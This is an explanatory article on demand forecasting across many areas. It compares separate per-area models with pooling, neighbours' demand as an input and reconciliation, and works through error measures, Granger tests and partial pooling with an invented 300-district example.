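# Forecasting demand in many areas at once: when do other areas' data improve on a separate model for each?

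## What it means to borrow information from other areas

Demand forecasting means estimating how much of a good or service people will ask for in a future period. Many organisations need a separate estimate for each area they serve. A medicine wholesaler plans deliveries to each district, for example, and a ride-hailing company wants to know how many cars each zone of a city will need. A planner at such a firm may have to produce several hundred forecasts every week and must choose how to make them.

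The simplest approach is to forecast one area at a time, fitting a separate model to each area's record of demand over time, its *area series*. An *independent model* uses only the area's own history, the calendar and known local inputs, such as a planned price cut or a branch's opening hours. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2021), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, call this the safest approach, in the sense that it makes the fewest assumptions, since it allows each series to come from its own process. But each model has little data. Two years of weekly records give only 104 numbers, with each week of the year appearing just twice, so a planner can easily mistake an accident for a pattern. The firm also holds records for every other area, and some of those areas probably behave similarly. Using those records will sometimes improve on a separate model for each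 area and sometimes only add noise.

### The independent model

The gain from borrowing other areas' data is measured against a separate model for each area, so a poor separate model makes borrowing look better than it is. Planners mostly choose among a few forms of separate model.

The *seasonal naive* forecast repeats the demand from the same point in the last cycle, so next week's forecast is the demand in the same week last year. It requires no fitting, but it repeats last year's chance variation along with the seasonal pattern. Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen (2023) devote a chapter of *Demand Forecasting for Executives and Professionals*, *Low-hanging fruit*, to such rules and recommend including them in every comparison as a baseline.

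*Exponential smoothing* keeps a running level, which serves as the forecast, and updates it each week:

new level = α × latest demand + (1 − α) × old level

When the smoothing parameter α is 0.3, exponential smoothing gives last week's demand a weight of 0.30, the week before 0.21, and the week before that 0.147, with smaller weights for earlier weeks. When α is 1, the forecast equals last week's demand. The online textbook chapter *Exponential Smoothing* presents the method as a compromise between repeating the last figure and averaging the whole history, which gives steady forecasts that are slow to react. Extended versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern.

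*Autoregression with calendar terms* is a regression of demand on its own recent past:

demand this week = constant + φ × demand last week + calendar terms + surprise

The coefficient φ measures persistence. If φ is 0.5, half of an unexpected rise carries over into the following week and a quarter into the week after. The calendar terms represent holidays, school terms and the time of year. The model can include other inputs only if their future values are known or predictable, a condition that Petropoulos, Laporte and colleagues (2023), in *Operational Research*, state for regression forecasts generally. Public holidays meet it because their dates are known in advance, but next week's temperature can be used only in the form of a weather forecast.

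### Three ways of borrowing

The planner can share coefficients across areas, either by estimating a single set from all areas' data together (*pooling*) or by pulling each area's own estimates part of the way towards the average of all areas (*partial pooling*). Another option is to add other areas' recent demand to an area's model as an input. The planner can also leave the area models alone and adjust the finished forecasts so that the area forecasts add up to the regional and total forecasts, which forecasters call *reconciliation*. Petropoulos and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions, using the names cross-learning, multivariate models and hierarchical forecasting.

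A planner can use any of these without the others. In a hypothetical region made up of two districts, North and South, demand last week was 20 units above its usual level in North and 40 above in South. The table gives next week's forecasts, also in units above the usual level. The last column shows what North's forecast would have been if South's demand had been at its usual level last week and every fitted coefficient had stayed the same.

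| Method | How North's forecast arises | North | South | North, after an ordinary week in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent models | 0.6 × 20 | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| Shared coefficient | 0.5 × 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Neighbour's past demand | 0.5 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 | 18 | 17 | 10 |
| Agreement with the total | 12 + half of a gap of 8 | 16 | 20 | 12 |

The independent models have a persistence of 0.6 in North and 0.4 in South. Pooling the two records gives 0.5 for both. South's history affects that estimate, but its latest week doesn't affect North's forecast, which is 10 whether or not demand in South surges. When each model also takes the neighbour's demand as an input, the districts keep their own coefficients (South's are 0.4 on itself and 0.05 on North), and the surge in South raises North's forecast from 10 to 18. In the last row, the planner starts from the independent forecasts, 12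 and 16, which add up to 28. A separate model of the regional total, which was 60 above its usual level, predicts 36. The planner adds half of the gap of 8 to each district's forecast, which keeps the arithmetic short, though there are better rules. South's latest week then affects North's forecast only through the total, and the two district models share no coefficients or inputs.

People most often confuse the shared coefficient with the neighbour's input when the model comes from machine learning. A *global model* is one machine-learning model trained on all the areas' series. A "local" method, as *ModelRadar* (2025) and many other papers define it, builds a separate model for each series. Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2022) point out in *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* that the distinction concerns how forecasters estimate the parameters and implies nothing about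 dependence between the series. A global model can be trained on 300 districts and then forecast one of them using only that district's series, which is the second row of the table on a larger scale.

A model that learns across series can use last year's records from other areas because, as Petropoulos and colleagues note, the reference data do not have to come from the same period as the series being forecast. But a model that uses neighbours' demand as an input needs last week's figure from every neighbour by Monday morning, so a district that reports late delays the forecasts for the districts around it.

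Forecasters often mix these approaches. Januschowski and colleagues describe hybrid models in which all series share some parameters and each series has its own values for the others. For example, a planner might estimate one holiday effect for the whole country but a separate persistence for each district. Such a model can also use demand in neighbouring districts as an input, and the planner can still reconcile its forecasts afterwards.

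### Spillover, common shock and similarity

Which kind of borrowing can help depends on why demand in different areas is related in the first place.

A *spillover* is an effect of past demand in one area on later demand in another. Suppose pharmacies in one district sell out of fever medicine, and the customers who went without drive to the next district the following week. The first district's record shows the surge before the extra demand reaches the second. A forecast for the second district should therefore use its neighbours' past demand as an input, because a shared coefficient alone would miss the effect.

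A *common shock* is an event that moves demand in many areas at the same time. For example, a cold snap raises heating oil orders in every district in the same week. The districts' orders may be very highly correlated, although no district's orders cause another's. By the time the planner sees the neighbours' figures, the district's own figure has risen too, so the neighbours' figures may add little. They can still help if the cold lasts, because each district's orders reflect local chance events as well as the weather, and an average over many districts shows the effect of the weather more clearly. If a storm crosses the country from west to east, western demand can also help predict eastern demand. So even when a neighbour's past demand improves a forecast, there may be no spillover. In both weather cases, an independent model that uses a good weather forecast might do just as well.

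Areas can also be similar without being connected. Two university towns 400 kilometres apart exchange no customers, and their terms may begin in different weeks, but demand in each falls by about a third when the students leave and recovers at about the same pace when they return. Last week's figure from one town does not help forecast demand in the other, but its history does, because it contains more examples of the same response. Pooling uses those examples to estimate the response for both towns. The risk here is *heterogeneity*, meaning real differences between areas in the coefficients that govern their demand. If one town loses a third of its demand in the holidays and the other a tenth, a common coefficient is wrong for both.

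Neighbouring suburbs are often alike, share the same weather, and have residents who shop across the boundary. A high correlation between two areas' series doesn't show which of these caused it.

### How to measure a gain

The *forecast origin* is the date at which the planner makes a forecast, and the forecast may not use any data from after that date. The *horizon* is how far ahead of the origin the forecast reaches. A forecast for week 80 has a horizon of one week if the planner makes it at the end of week 79, and a horizon of four weeks, which is harder, if the planner makes it at the end of week 76. *Forecasting competitions*, a chapter by Kolassa and co-authors, gives the general rule that a forecast should use only the information available when the forecaster prepares it. It is easy to break this rule by accident, for example by testing a model with the actual weather of the coming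 week when the planner would have had only a weather forecast. The model then looks better in the test than it will be in use.

In a *rolling-origin test*, the planner repeats the forecast from many successive origins, each time using only the data available at that origin. With 104 weeks of records, the planner could fit every model to weeks 1 to 78 and forecast weeks 79 to 82, then add week 79 to the data and forecast weeks 80 to 83, and continue until week 100 is the last origin. That gives 23 origins, and for each area 23 errors at each horizon from one week to four. Testing from a single origin takes much less work but is less trustworthy. *Rolling Origin* (Svetunkov, 2025) explains that an outlier or a sudden change of level can then let a poor model beat a more suitable one. A model's fit to the historical data is not a substitute for this test, because added complexity keeps improving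 the fit after the forecasts have begun to get worse.

A forecast's error is the forecast minus the demand that followed. The *mean absolute error* is the average size of the errors. The *mean squared error* is the average of their squares, so it gives large errors far more weight. The two measures can rank the same forecasts differently. In an artificial example from the book's chapter *Error measures*, demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. One forecast is always 11 and the other is always half a unit below demand, so the second is better on both measures. If demand in one month is 20 instead of 10 and the forecasts stay the same, the mean absolute errors become 1.8 and 1.5, and the mean squared errors become 9 and 11.25. The second forecast is still better on mean absolute error but worse on mean squared error.

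The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes, and the one with the lowest expected absolute error is their median. In a small district that orders nothing in most weeks, the median is zero, so a planner who picks models by absolute error may end up with one that always forecasts zero demand.

Both measures are in units of demand (or squared units), so a few large districts can dominate any average over areas. A *relative error* avoids this by dividing a model's average error by that of a baseline over the same weeks. If the baseline has a mean squared error of 10 and the model has one of 8, the relative error is 0.8. Hyndman and Koehler, in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006), object to dividing the errors forecast by forecast because the resulting ratios have no defined mean, so it is safer to average first and then divide. The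 right baseline depends on the purpose. Beating the seasonal naive forecast shows that a model is useful, but the model must beat a good independent model to show that other areas' data are useful.

### An invented example with 300 districts

An invented supplier makes these quantities concrete. It serves 300 districts and holds 104 weeks of data for each. The calendar pattern is known and already subtracted, which no real planner enjoys (a real one would have to re-estimate it at every forecast origin), so each number is a deviation from what is usual for that week. Deviations fade by half from one week to the next:

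deviation this week = 0.5 × deviation last week + surprise

The surprise averages zero and has variance s². Nothing in the district's own past predicts it. Repeated substitution gives the deviations themselves a variance of s² / (1 − 0.5²), or 1.33 s². From the same equation one can work out the mean squared error of some simple forecasts, here in multiples of s²:

| Horizon | Best forecast from the district's own past | Calendar pattern alone | Latest deviation carried forward unchanged |
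|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 weeks | 1.25 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 4 weeks | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.50 |

At one week, the best forecast from the district's own past has a relative error of 0.75 against either baseline. The same forecast scores 0.87 on mean absolute error if the surprises follow a normal distribution, so the same improvement can be reported as a reduction of 25 per cent or 13 per cent. At four weeks, the result depends on the baseline. The model scores 0.53 against the deviation carried forward, but 0.996 against the calendar pattern alone, because almost nothing of the original deviation is left by then.

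In the basic version of this invented example, every district has the same persistence and surprises in different districts are unrelated, so neighbours' past demand is useless as an input. Sharing a coefficient can still help, because the planner doesn't know that the persistence is 0.5 and must estimate it, from 103 pairs of successive weeks in one district or from 30,900 in all of them. If the persistence differs between districts, the shared coefficient still draws on the larger sample but fits none of them exactly. If part of one district's surprise depends on last week's demand next door, using that demand as an input can reduce the error below s².

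## Checking whether other areas contain useful information

Before building a joint model, a planner can check with fairly little effort whether other areas' demand would help as an input. A neighbour's past demand is useful only if it predicts part of the independent models' errors. This check doesn't show whether sharing coefficients would help, because sharing can help even when the errors in different areas are unrelated.

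### Comparing errors between areas

The planner first fits the best available independent model to each area, using the calendar and all known local inputs, and keeps its one-week-ahead errors. Correlating demand instead of these errors would be misleading. For example, ice cream sales in two towns rise together every summer, but each town's own model already predicts the rise, so the other town's sales don't improve that prediction. The planner should also check that each area's errors are uncorrelated with its own earlier errors. If they are correlated, the model has missed a pattern in the area's history, and a neighbour's demand may look useful only because it follows the same pattern.

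The next step is to correlate each area's errors with other areas' errors in the same week and in earlier weeks. The invented supplier with 300 districts has 44,850 pairs to compare in the same week. With a lag of one week it has 89,700, because one district's errors may predict another's but not the reverse. Over 104 weeks, the correlation between two unrelated series typically differs from zero by about 0.10, and in one case in twenty by more than 0.19.

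Only the correlations with earlier weeks directly affect the forecast. Suppose the surprises in two districts, North and South, have a correlation of 0.6 in the same week. When the planner makes next week's forecasts, neither surprise has happened yet. The planner knows that they will probably be high together or low together, but not which, so the best forecast for North does not change.

Positive correlation between districts' forecast errors in the same week makes the total more uncertain, because errors in the same direction don't cancel. If the errors of 300 districts have equal variances and every pair has a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of the error in the total is about 9.5 times what it would be if the errors were uncorrelated. A planner deciding how much reserve stock to hold centrally needs to know this, even though it doesn't change any district's forecast.

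### When same-week correlation does help

One exception is that neighbours' figures may arrive sooner. If South reports on Sunday and North on Wednesday, a planner working on Monday knows South's latest surprise but not North's. The textbook chapter *Systems of Regression Equations* gives a similar example from finance, in which an unusually high return on one share provides some information about the return on another. In the invented example, where deviations have a persistence of 0.5, North's late report turns next week's forecast into a two-week-ahead forecast with a mean squared error of 1.25 s². With a correlation of 0.6, South's figure removes 36 per cent of the uncertainty about North's missing surprise, reducing the error to 1.16 s².

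Data from several areas can also give a more precise estimate of a factor they share. In an invented variant of the 300-district example, a wave of illness affects demand everywhere. The wave's strength has a persistence of 0.8 from week to week, and each district's figure is that strength plus local chance variation of the same variance. One district's record therefore gives only an imprecise estimate of the wave's strength. The table shows the smallest mean squared error a planner can achieve for one district, in multiples of the local variance.

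| Districts whose records the planner combines | Mean squared error one week ahead | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | – |
| 10 | 1.41 | 12% |
| 300 | 1.36 | 15% |

Data from ten districts give most of the benefit. In this variant, the errors of two districts' separate models have a correlation of 0.3 in the same week and 0.15 one week apart, so comparing one district's errors with another's from earlier weeks would show that sharing data could improve the forecasts. Factor models, which estimate such shared movements from many series, are one way to do this.

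The remaining exception is that other areas' data can improve the estimates of a model's coefficients. In 1962 the economist Arnold Zellner proposed a way to jointly estimate several regressions that are connected only by correlated errors, which he called *seemingly unrelated regressions*. If North and South both jump in the same week, joint estimation attributes part of North's jump to the error they share, so the jump distorts North's coefficients less. According to *Systems of Regression Equations*, the gain grows with the correlation between the errors and shrinks as the equations' inputs become more alike. There is no gain if the errors are uncorrelated or if every equation has exactly the same inputs, as happens when each district's model contains last week's demand in all districts.

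Even in a favourable case, joint estimation improves forecasts only slightly. With two districts, an error correlation of 0.6 and unrelated inputs, it lowers the variance of each estimated coefficient by 36 per cent. But estimating one coefficient from 104 weeks of data adds only about 1 per cent to the squared error (derived in the next subsection), so joint estimation reduces the squared error by about a third of one per cent.

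The method also requires an estimate of the correlations between all the errors, and the usual estimate can't be used when there are more areas than periods. The textbook's example has 48 American states but only 17 years of data, so it merges the states into nine regions. A supplier with 300 districts and 104 weeks of data would have the same problem.

### How strong a link must be to pay for itself

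Adding a neighbour's demand to an area's model introduces some error even when the two areas' demand is related, because the planner must estimate the neighbour's coefficient from limited data. The neighbour's data improve the forecast only when this error is smaller than the error from leaving them out.

Part of the neighbour's latest demand is already predictable from the area's own inputs. Call the remainder the new part, and its variance v. If b is the true coefficient,

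demand next week = forecast from the area's own inputs + b × new part + surprise

where the surprise has variance s². Leaving the neighbour out means missing the term b × new part every week, which adds b²v to the mean squared error. Including the neighbour means using an estimate of b. From T weeks of data, that estimate has a variance of about s² / (T × v). The forecast multiplies the mistake in b by the new part, so the added squared error is

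s² / (T × v) × v = s² / T

The variance v cancels, so the added error is the same for every input, whatever its scale. Including the input reduces forecast error when b²v is greater than s²/T.

This rule is easier to apply as a correlation. The *partial correlation* is the correlation between next week's demand and the neighbour's latest demand after the planner removes from both what the area's own inputs explain. Its square is b²v / (b²v + s²), which equals 1/(T + 1) at break-even, so the partial correlation must exceed roughly 1/√T. That threshold is 0.14 with 52 weeks of data, 0.10 with 104 weeks and 0.06 with 260 weeks.

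The table shows the calculation for 104 weeks. Errors are in multiples of s² and exclude the error added by estimating the area's own coefficients, which is about the same for both models.

| True partial correlation | Error without the neighbour | Error with the neighbour | Change from adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.010 | +1.0% |
| 0.05 | 1.003 | 1.010 | +0.7% |
| 0.10 | 1.010 | 1.010 | none |
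| 0.20 | 1.042 | 1.010 | −3.1% |
| 0.30 | 1.099 | 1.010 | −8.1% |

The correlation between an area's error and a neighbour's earlier error is a quick approximation to the partial correlation, but it can be too low. If the two areas' errors in the same week are highly correlated, the area's own latest demand already contains much of the information in the neighbour's. With a same-week correlation of 0.8, a partial correlation of 0.10 appears as a correlation of only 0.06 between the area's error and the neighbour's earlier one. A regression on both areas' past demand gives the partial correlation directly.

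Clark and McCracken (2009), in *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability*, derived the same trade-off for a broad class of time series and turned it into a test. The test starts from the assumption that forecasts with and without the added input are equally accurate. An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the coefficient is zero, but a coefficient can differ from zero and still be too small to be worth estimating. For one added input and a 10 per cent significance level, the change of assumption raises the threshold for the test statistic from 2.706 to 5.217. With 104 weeks of data, the estimated partial correlation has to reach about 0.22 instead of 0.16. Both figures are well above the break-even value of 0.10 because the estimate has a standard error of about 0.10, so a neighbour with no link at all could easily produce an estimate of 0.10.

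Near the break-even point, the planner can average the forecasts from the models with and without the input. Clark and McCracken, in *Combining Forecasts From Nested Models* (2006), showed that when the two models are equally accurate, their simple average is the best forecast. Averaging halves both the missing effect and the error in the coefficient, so each adds only a quarter as much squared error. Together they add half of s²/T, whereas either model alone adds all of it. In their applications, the gains from averaging were often small but very consistent.

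Estimating coefficients for k separate neighbours adds about k × s²/T to the expected squared forecast error, where T is the number of weeks. Six neighbours therefore add 5.8 per cent of s² at 104 weeks, and they are worth including only if together they explain more than that. The approximation becomes too low as k approaches T. With 50 normally distributed inputs, it gives 48 per cent, while the expected increase is about 94 per cent. With 299 neighbours and 104 weeks, there are more coefficients than observations, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the history perfectly and least squares has no unique solution. If the planner combines the neighbours into one weighted average with weights fixed in advance (a *spatial lag*), there is only one coefficient to estimate, and the added error falls back to about 1 per cent of s².

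### Granger causality and false positives

Economists have a standard test for whether one series helps predict another. A series *Granger-causes* a second series if adding its past to the other available information, including the second series' own past, improves predictions of the second. The economist Clive Granger introduced the idea in 1969, and it concerns only prediction.

To run the test, the planner fits the area's model with and without several weeks of the neighbour's past demand. The F-statistic compares the improvement in fit with what chance alone would produce. Unlike a list of error correlations, the test examines several lags together while controlling for the area's own history. It can therefore detect an effect that is spread over three weeks and may be too weak to notice in any one of them.

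But a significant result is weak evidence that forecasts will improve. Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, examined up to 43 possible predictors of economic growth and inflation in each of seven countries, using data from 1959 to 1999. Most of the predictors were asset prices, such as interest rates and share prices. They concluded that a significant Granger statistic contained little or no information about whether a predictor had been reliable, mainly because relationships that held in one period often failed in the next. The relationship between demand in neighbouring districts may be more stable than the one between share prices and growth, but a new road or a competitor's new branch can change it too. *Nonlinear Permuted Granger Causality* (2023) argues that tests on data not used for fitting are closer to Granger's idea than tests on the fitted data.

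Testing many districts also produces false positives. If no district in the invented example influenced any other, testing all 89,700 ordered pairs at the 5 per cent level would still produce about 4,485 significant results. For a single district with 299 candidates, the strongest chance correlation would typically be close to 0.3. A planner who trusted it would expect an 8 per cent improvement (last row of the break-even table) but get a 1 per cent loss (first row).

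A much stricter threshold removes the false links but also many real ones. To keep the chance of even one false result among all the pairs below 5 per cent, the planner would have to ignore estimated correlations below about 0.46, so most links with a true value of 0.2 or 0.3 would go undetected. Running fewer tests helps more, for example by choosing each district's six nearest neighbours from a map before looking at the errors. That leaves 1,800 tests and about 90 false results.

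The tests can also miss real links. *Granger causality test for heteroskedastic and structural-break time series* (2023) reports simulations with 150 pairs of series in each experiment. The standard F-test correctly found no link in 94 per cent of unrelated pairs, close to the intended 95. It detected 75 per cent of real links in the easiest setting, 57 per cent when the series contained sudden breaks, and 33 per cent when the size of the random variation changed over time. Each series had 600 observations, equivalent to more than eleven years of weekly demand.

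When pairs are tested one at a time, a neighbour may also look informative only because it resembles a third district that the test leaves out. Hecq, Margaritella and Smeekes (2019), in *Granger Causality Testing in High-Dimensional VARs*, study tests that control for all the other series at once. A *vector autoregression*, in which every series depends on the past of every series, has 90,000 coefficients for 300 districts even with a single lag, and the invented supplier has only 31,200 observations. One way to reduce the number of coefficients is the *lasso*, a regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. But an ordinary test on the inputs that the lasso keeps is invalid, because the same data were used to choose them. Hecq and colleagues run the lasso once to predict the series of interest and once to predict the suspected cause, keep every control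 that either run selects, and then test for the link. The procedure performed well in their simulations. It makes the test of a chosen link more trustworthy, but the planner still has to allow for the number of links tested.

### Missing weather and holiday inputs

The effect of an input missing from the independent models can look exactly like a spillover. This happens with the storm that crosses a country from west to east, and also if school holidays begin a week earlier in the west and the models have no holiday term. Hecq and colleagues describe the general case, in which two series depend on an omitted third series.

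Such links can be strong and numerous. Suppose a missing weather variable explains a quarter of the variance of every district's errors and reaches the east one week after the west. Each western district's error then has a 0.25 correlation with each eastern district's error a week later, well above break-even. If the invented supplier has 150 districts on each side, this omission creates 22,500 apparent spillovers.

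Longer records don't solve the problem. *Causal Inference by Identification of Vector Autoregressive Processes with Hidden Components* (2014) reports simulations of two observed series and one hidden series, with records of 100 to 5,000 observations. The error of the ordinary Granger estimate stayed substantially above that of a method that allowed for the hidden series. The paper's theory also implies that the ordinary estimate's error does not, in general, shrink to zero as the record grows.

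The planner can fix this by adding the calendar and weather inputs to the independent models, recalculating the errors and repeating the comparison. If the correlations with earlier weeks disappear, the neighbours' data were only a substitute for the missing inputs. A rougher check is to subtract each week's average error across all districts from each district's error, which can reveal common shocks that no measured input captures. This works only if a shock reaches all districts at the same time and with similar strength, so it would not remove the delayed weather effect in the example.

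Data from a neighbouring area can still improve forecasts when they serve as a proxy for an unavailable input, but the planner should not use the relationship to predict the effects of a decision. A promotion that raises western demand would not raise eastern demand a week later, although the fitted model would predict an increase.

### Different horizons and models favour different neighbours

A ranking of the most informative neighbours may hold only for the horizon and the model used to produce it. In *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting* (September 2026), Choi, Park and Cho measured the importance of other series in three ways and found that the three measures often gave different results. Their nine datasets covered road traffic, electricity use, solar power, weather and power transformers, with between 7 and 883 series each.

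They measured statistical relatedness by correlating one series now with another series some steps later. They measured usefulness by how much a simple model's error fell when they added another series to it. The model was a ridge regression, which pulls coefficients towards zero, and it summarised each history by its latest value, two recent averages and a recent change. Like the partial correlation, this measure counted only what the forecast series' own history did not already explain. They fitted the model to the first 70 per cent of the training period and measured usefulness on the rest. The third measure was how much a trained model relied on a series. They replaced that series' recent history with a stretch from another time and recorded how much the forecasts worsened.

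The series most related to a given series changed greatly with the forecast horizon. For each of 307 traffic sensors in one dataset, Choi and colleagues listed the ten sensors most correlated with its traffic five minutes later, and made a second list for four hours later. The two lists did not overlap for more than nine sensors in ten. Choi and colleagues correlated the traffic itself rather than the errors of independent models, so some of this change may reflect rush hours at different times of day. In 18 of 20 comparisons on the other kinds of data, the lists also changed more than estimation noise would explain.

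Choosing the useful series separately for each horizon gave lower errors than using one selection for all horizons in 21 of 32 comparisons. The average improvement was 5.2 per cent, but the median was only 1.0 per cent because a few of the traffic improvements were very large. These figures compare two ways of selecting series, so they don't show how much other series improve on a model without them. The results also depended on the set-up. For the four-hour traffic forecasts, the horizon-specific choice reduced the error by 29 per cent with 128 candidate sensors for each target, but increased it by 9 per cent with 64. On the transformer data, the combined error fell in all eight comparisons, but only 29 per cent of the individual forecasts improved.

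The researchers also examined three neural networks that take all the series as input together. In the network they studied most closely, scrambling all the other series raised the squared error by an average of 16 per cent, so the network was using them. But when the series were ranked by how much each network relied on them, the rankings were almost unrelated across networks, with typical correlations between −0.09 and 0.10. A series' usefulness in the ridge regression didn't predict how much the networks relied on it either. A network restricted to the series that were most useful in the ridge regression at each horizon performed only 0.2 per cent better than one restricted to a single selection for all horizons.

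A more cautious use of other series worked better. Choi and colleagues took a global model that reads one series at a time, left it unchanged, and added a small, limited correction based on the other series. The most conservative version reduced the error in 12 of 16 comparisons, by 0.4 per cent on average.

These datasets have between about 17,000 and 70,000 time steps, so any ranking of individual neighbours based on 104 weeks of data will probably be much less stable. A planner who needs forecasts for both one and four weeks ahead should calculate the partial correlations separately for each horizon. A neighbour that adds nothing to a linear regression may still help a different kind of model, but the planner can find out only by testing that model.

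## Sharing model coefficients across areas

Sharing coefficients helps when demand responds similarly to the same inputs in many areas and each area's own record is too short to measure that response precisely.

### Four ways to estimate a linear model

Suppose demand in each area follows a linear model with one input, such as last week's demand or the current price:

demand = level + slope × input + surprise

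The level is the constant term. The planner decides whether the areas should have their own levels and slopes.

| Method | Levels | Slopes | Coefficients for 300 districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate coefficients | one per area | one per area | 600 |
| Full pooling | one for all | one for all | 2 |
| Fixed effects | one per area | one for all | 301 |
| Partial pooling | one per area, pulled towards the average | one per area, pulled towards the average | 600 |

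The planner estimates separate coefficients by fitting one regression per area. Full pooling fits a single regression to all the records, as if they came from one place. With *fixed effects*, the planner subtracts each area's average from its demand and from its input, fits one slope to what remains, and then calculates each area's level. Partial pooling by *empirical Bayes* uses the data to calculate how far to pull the separate estimates toward each other.

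### Why areas usually need their own levels

Full pooling fails when areas differ in size. In the invented example of 300 districts, suppose the planner forecasts demand itself instead of deviations from the usual level. Persistence is 0.5 in every district, but the standard deviation of usual demand across districts is three times that of a typical district's weekly fluctuations. Full pooling then gives a persistence of 0.95, because a large district has high demand week after week, and a regression with a single level for all districts counts this as persistence. The forecasts carry 95 per cent of a surge into the next week, when half of it should fade. This adds 30 per cent of s², the variance of the surprises, to the mean squared error, and longer records don't reduce it. With fixed effects, the estimate is close to 0.5.

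*Pooling in Tourism Demand Forecasting* (2019) found the same problem in real data. The study compared short-term forecasts of domestic tourism demand in 341 Chinese cities from pooled models, separate regressions and a naive forecast. Full pooling did much worse than all the other models. Adding fixed effects markedly improved accuracy, which suggests that lasting features of the cities account for most of the differences between them. Adding spatial effects, which link a city's demand to that of other cities, improved accuracy only slightly. Pooling improved the forecasts once the models included both spatial and temporal effects.

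In *Spatial-temporal forecasting of tourism demand*, Yang and Zhang found lower average errors with spatial models than with non-spatial ones for foreign visitors to 29 Chinese provincial regions. But the spatial models shared coefficients across regions as well as using neighbours' demand, while each non-spatial model used only one region's series, so sharing coefficients may explain some of the improvement. The 341-city study isolates the neighbours' contribution better because it added spatial effects to models that were already pooled.

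An area's size can still affect the common slope when each area has its own level. In a fixed-effects regression, the common slope is a weighted average of the areas' own slopes, and an area's weight depends on how much its input varies. If fluctuations are proportional to size, a district ten times as large as another has 100 times the weight, so a few cities may determine the slope for the whole country. The planner can prevent this before pooling by dividing each area's demand by its average or by taking the logarithm of demand.

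### When a common slope beats separate slopes

Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2026), in *Forecasting with panel data*, worked out when pooling beats separate estimation. Panel data are records of many units, such as areas, over the same periods. With many areas, the average squared forecast errors are approximately

separate coefficients: σ² + h/T

pooled coefficients: σ² + Δ

Here σ² is the average variance of the surprises, which neither method can predict, and T is the number of periods in each record. The term h/T is the error added by estimating every area's coefficients from its own data. It shrinks as records grow, and differences between areas do not affect it. The term Δ is the average squared error from using common coefficients that are wrong for individual areas. Adding more areas or periods does not shrink it towards zero.

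The size of h depends on the current inputs. For a model with one level and one slope, and an input that past demand doesn't influence, h is about σ² × (1 + z²), where z is the distance of the current input from its average, in standard deviations. Errors in a separate model's coefficients therefore affect its forecast least in an ordinary week, when the input is near its average. When the input is two standard deviations away, h is five times as large as at the average, because an error in the slope then has a greater effect on the forecast.

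The change in error from pooling, relative to separate estimation, is

(Δ − h/T) / (σ² + h/T)

A negative value means pooling is more accurate. The two methods are equally accurate when T equals h/Δ, and separate estimation is more accurate with longer records. The comparison between fixed effects and separate coefficients is nearly the same, except that both methods estimate the levels separately, so only differences in the slopes matter.

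In the invented example, the calendar pattern and usual level are known, so persistence is the only coefficient to estimate. Suppose it averages 0.5 but differs between districts. An estimate from T weeks of one district's data has a variance of about 0.75/T, because the variance of the surprises is 0.75 times the variance of the deviations. If true persistence has a standard deviation of τ across districts, a common value is better than separate estimates when τ² is less than 0.75/T.

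If τ is 0.2, about two-thirds of districts have a persistence between 0.3 and 0.7, and a common slope gives better forecasts than separate slopes only with less than about 19 weeks of data. If τ is 0.05, a common slope is better with up to about 300 weeks. With 104 weeks of data, a common slope would raise the mean squared error by 4.3 per cent if τ is 0.2 and lower it by 0.6 per cent if τ is 0.05.

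These are approximations. Districts with higher persistence also have larger fluctuations, so they receive more weight in the common slope. Pesaran and colleagues call this *correlated heterogeneity* and show that it is almost unavoidable when past demand is an input. If the 300 slopes are spread evenly around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, their formulas give a common slope of about 0.57 and a break-even point of 16 weeks instead of 19. With records that short, estimates of persistence are also too low on average, so neither figure is exact.

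Common shocks make the estimate of the common slope less precise, because districts that experience the same weather don't provide independent evidence. If surprises in every pair of districts have a same-week correlation of 0.3, a slope estimated from all 300 districts is only as precise as one from about 11 unrelated districts. That is still far more precise than an estimate from a single district. The theory of Pesaran and colleagues assumes that areas are independent or only weakly related, and they suggest adding common factors to the model when areas are strongly related.

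The planner can also pool within groups of similar areas, such as university towns or rural districts. This reduces Δ while keeping most of the data. The theory applies to each group separately if the planner defines the groups in advance and each group contains enough areas.

### Combining the two forecasts

The planner doesn't have to choose between separate and pooled forecasts. A weighted average of the two is

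combined forecast = ω × separate forecast + (1 − ω) × pooled forecast

and the weight that gives the lowest average squared error is

ω = (Δ − ψ/T) / (Δ + h/T − 2ψ/T)

The new term, ψ/T, is the average product of the two methods' errors due to wrong coefficients. It is zero when past demand does not affect the inputs, as with weather. The weight on the separate forecast is then Δ / (Δ + h/T), which is larger when areas differ more or records are longer.

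When last week's demand is an input, ψ is generally not zero, because estimates from short records are biased. Pesaran and colleagues estimate the bias by fitting each model to the whole record and to each half of it. The bias is larger in the half records, so the average of the two half-record estimates differs from the whole-record estimate by roughly the size of the whole-record bias.

Every area has the same weight, ω. A separate weight for each area would be better in principle, but it is harder to estimate from that area's record alone. Combining data from hundreds of areas gives a fairly reliable estimate of one common weight.

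### Partial pooling by empirical Bayes

Empirical Bayes averages the coefficients instead of the forecasts. For a single slope,

partially pooled slope = w × own slope + (1 − w) × average slope

w = τ² / (τ² + v)

where τ² is the variance of the true slopes across areas and v is the sampling variance of the area's own estimate. In the invented example, v is 0.75/T, or 0.0072 at 104 weeks. The own slope's weight is then 0.85 if τ is 0.2 and 0.26 if τ is 0.05. If a district's own record gives a persistence of 0.7 and the average is 0.5, the planner would use 0.67 in the first case and 0.55 in the second.

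The table shows how much each method adds to the squared error in this example, as a percentage of s². The figures assume that the average slope and τ are known, which is nearly true with 300 unrelated districts.

| Spread of true slopes (τ) | Weeks of data | Own slope | Common slope | Partial pooling | Weight on own slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 104 | 1.0 | 5.3 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
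| 0.2 | 520 | 0.2 | 5.3 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
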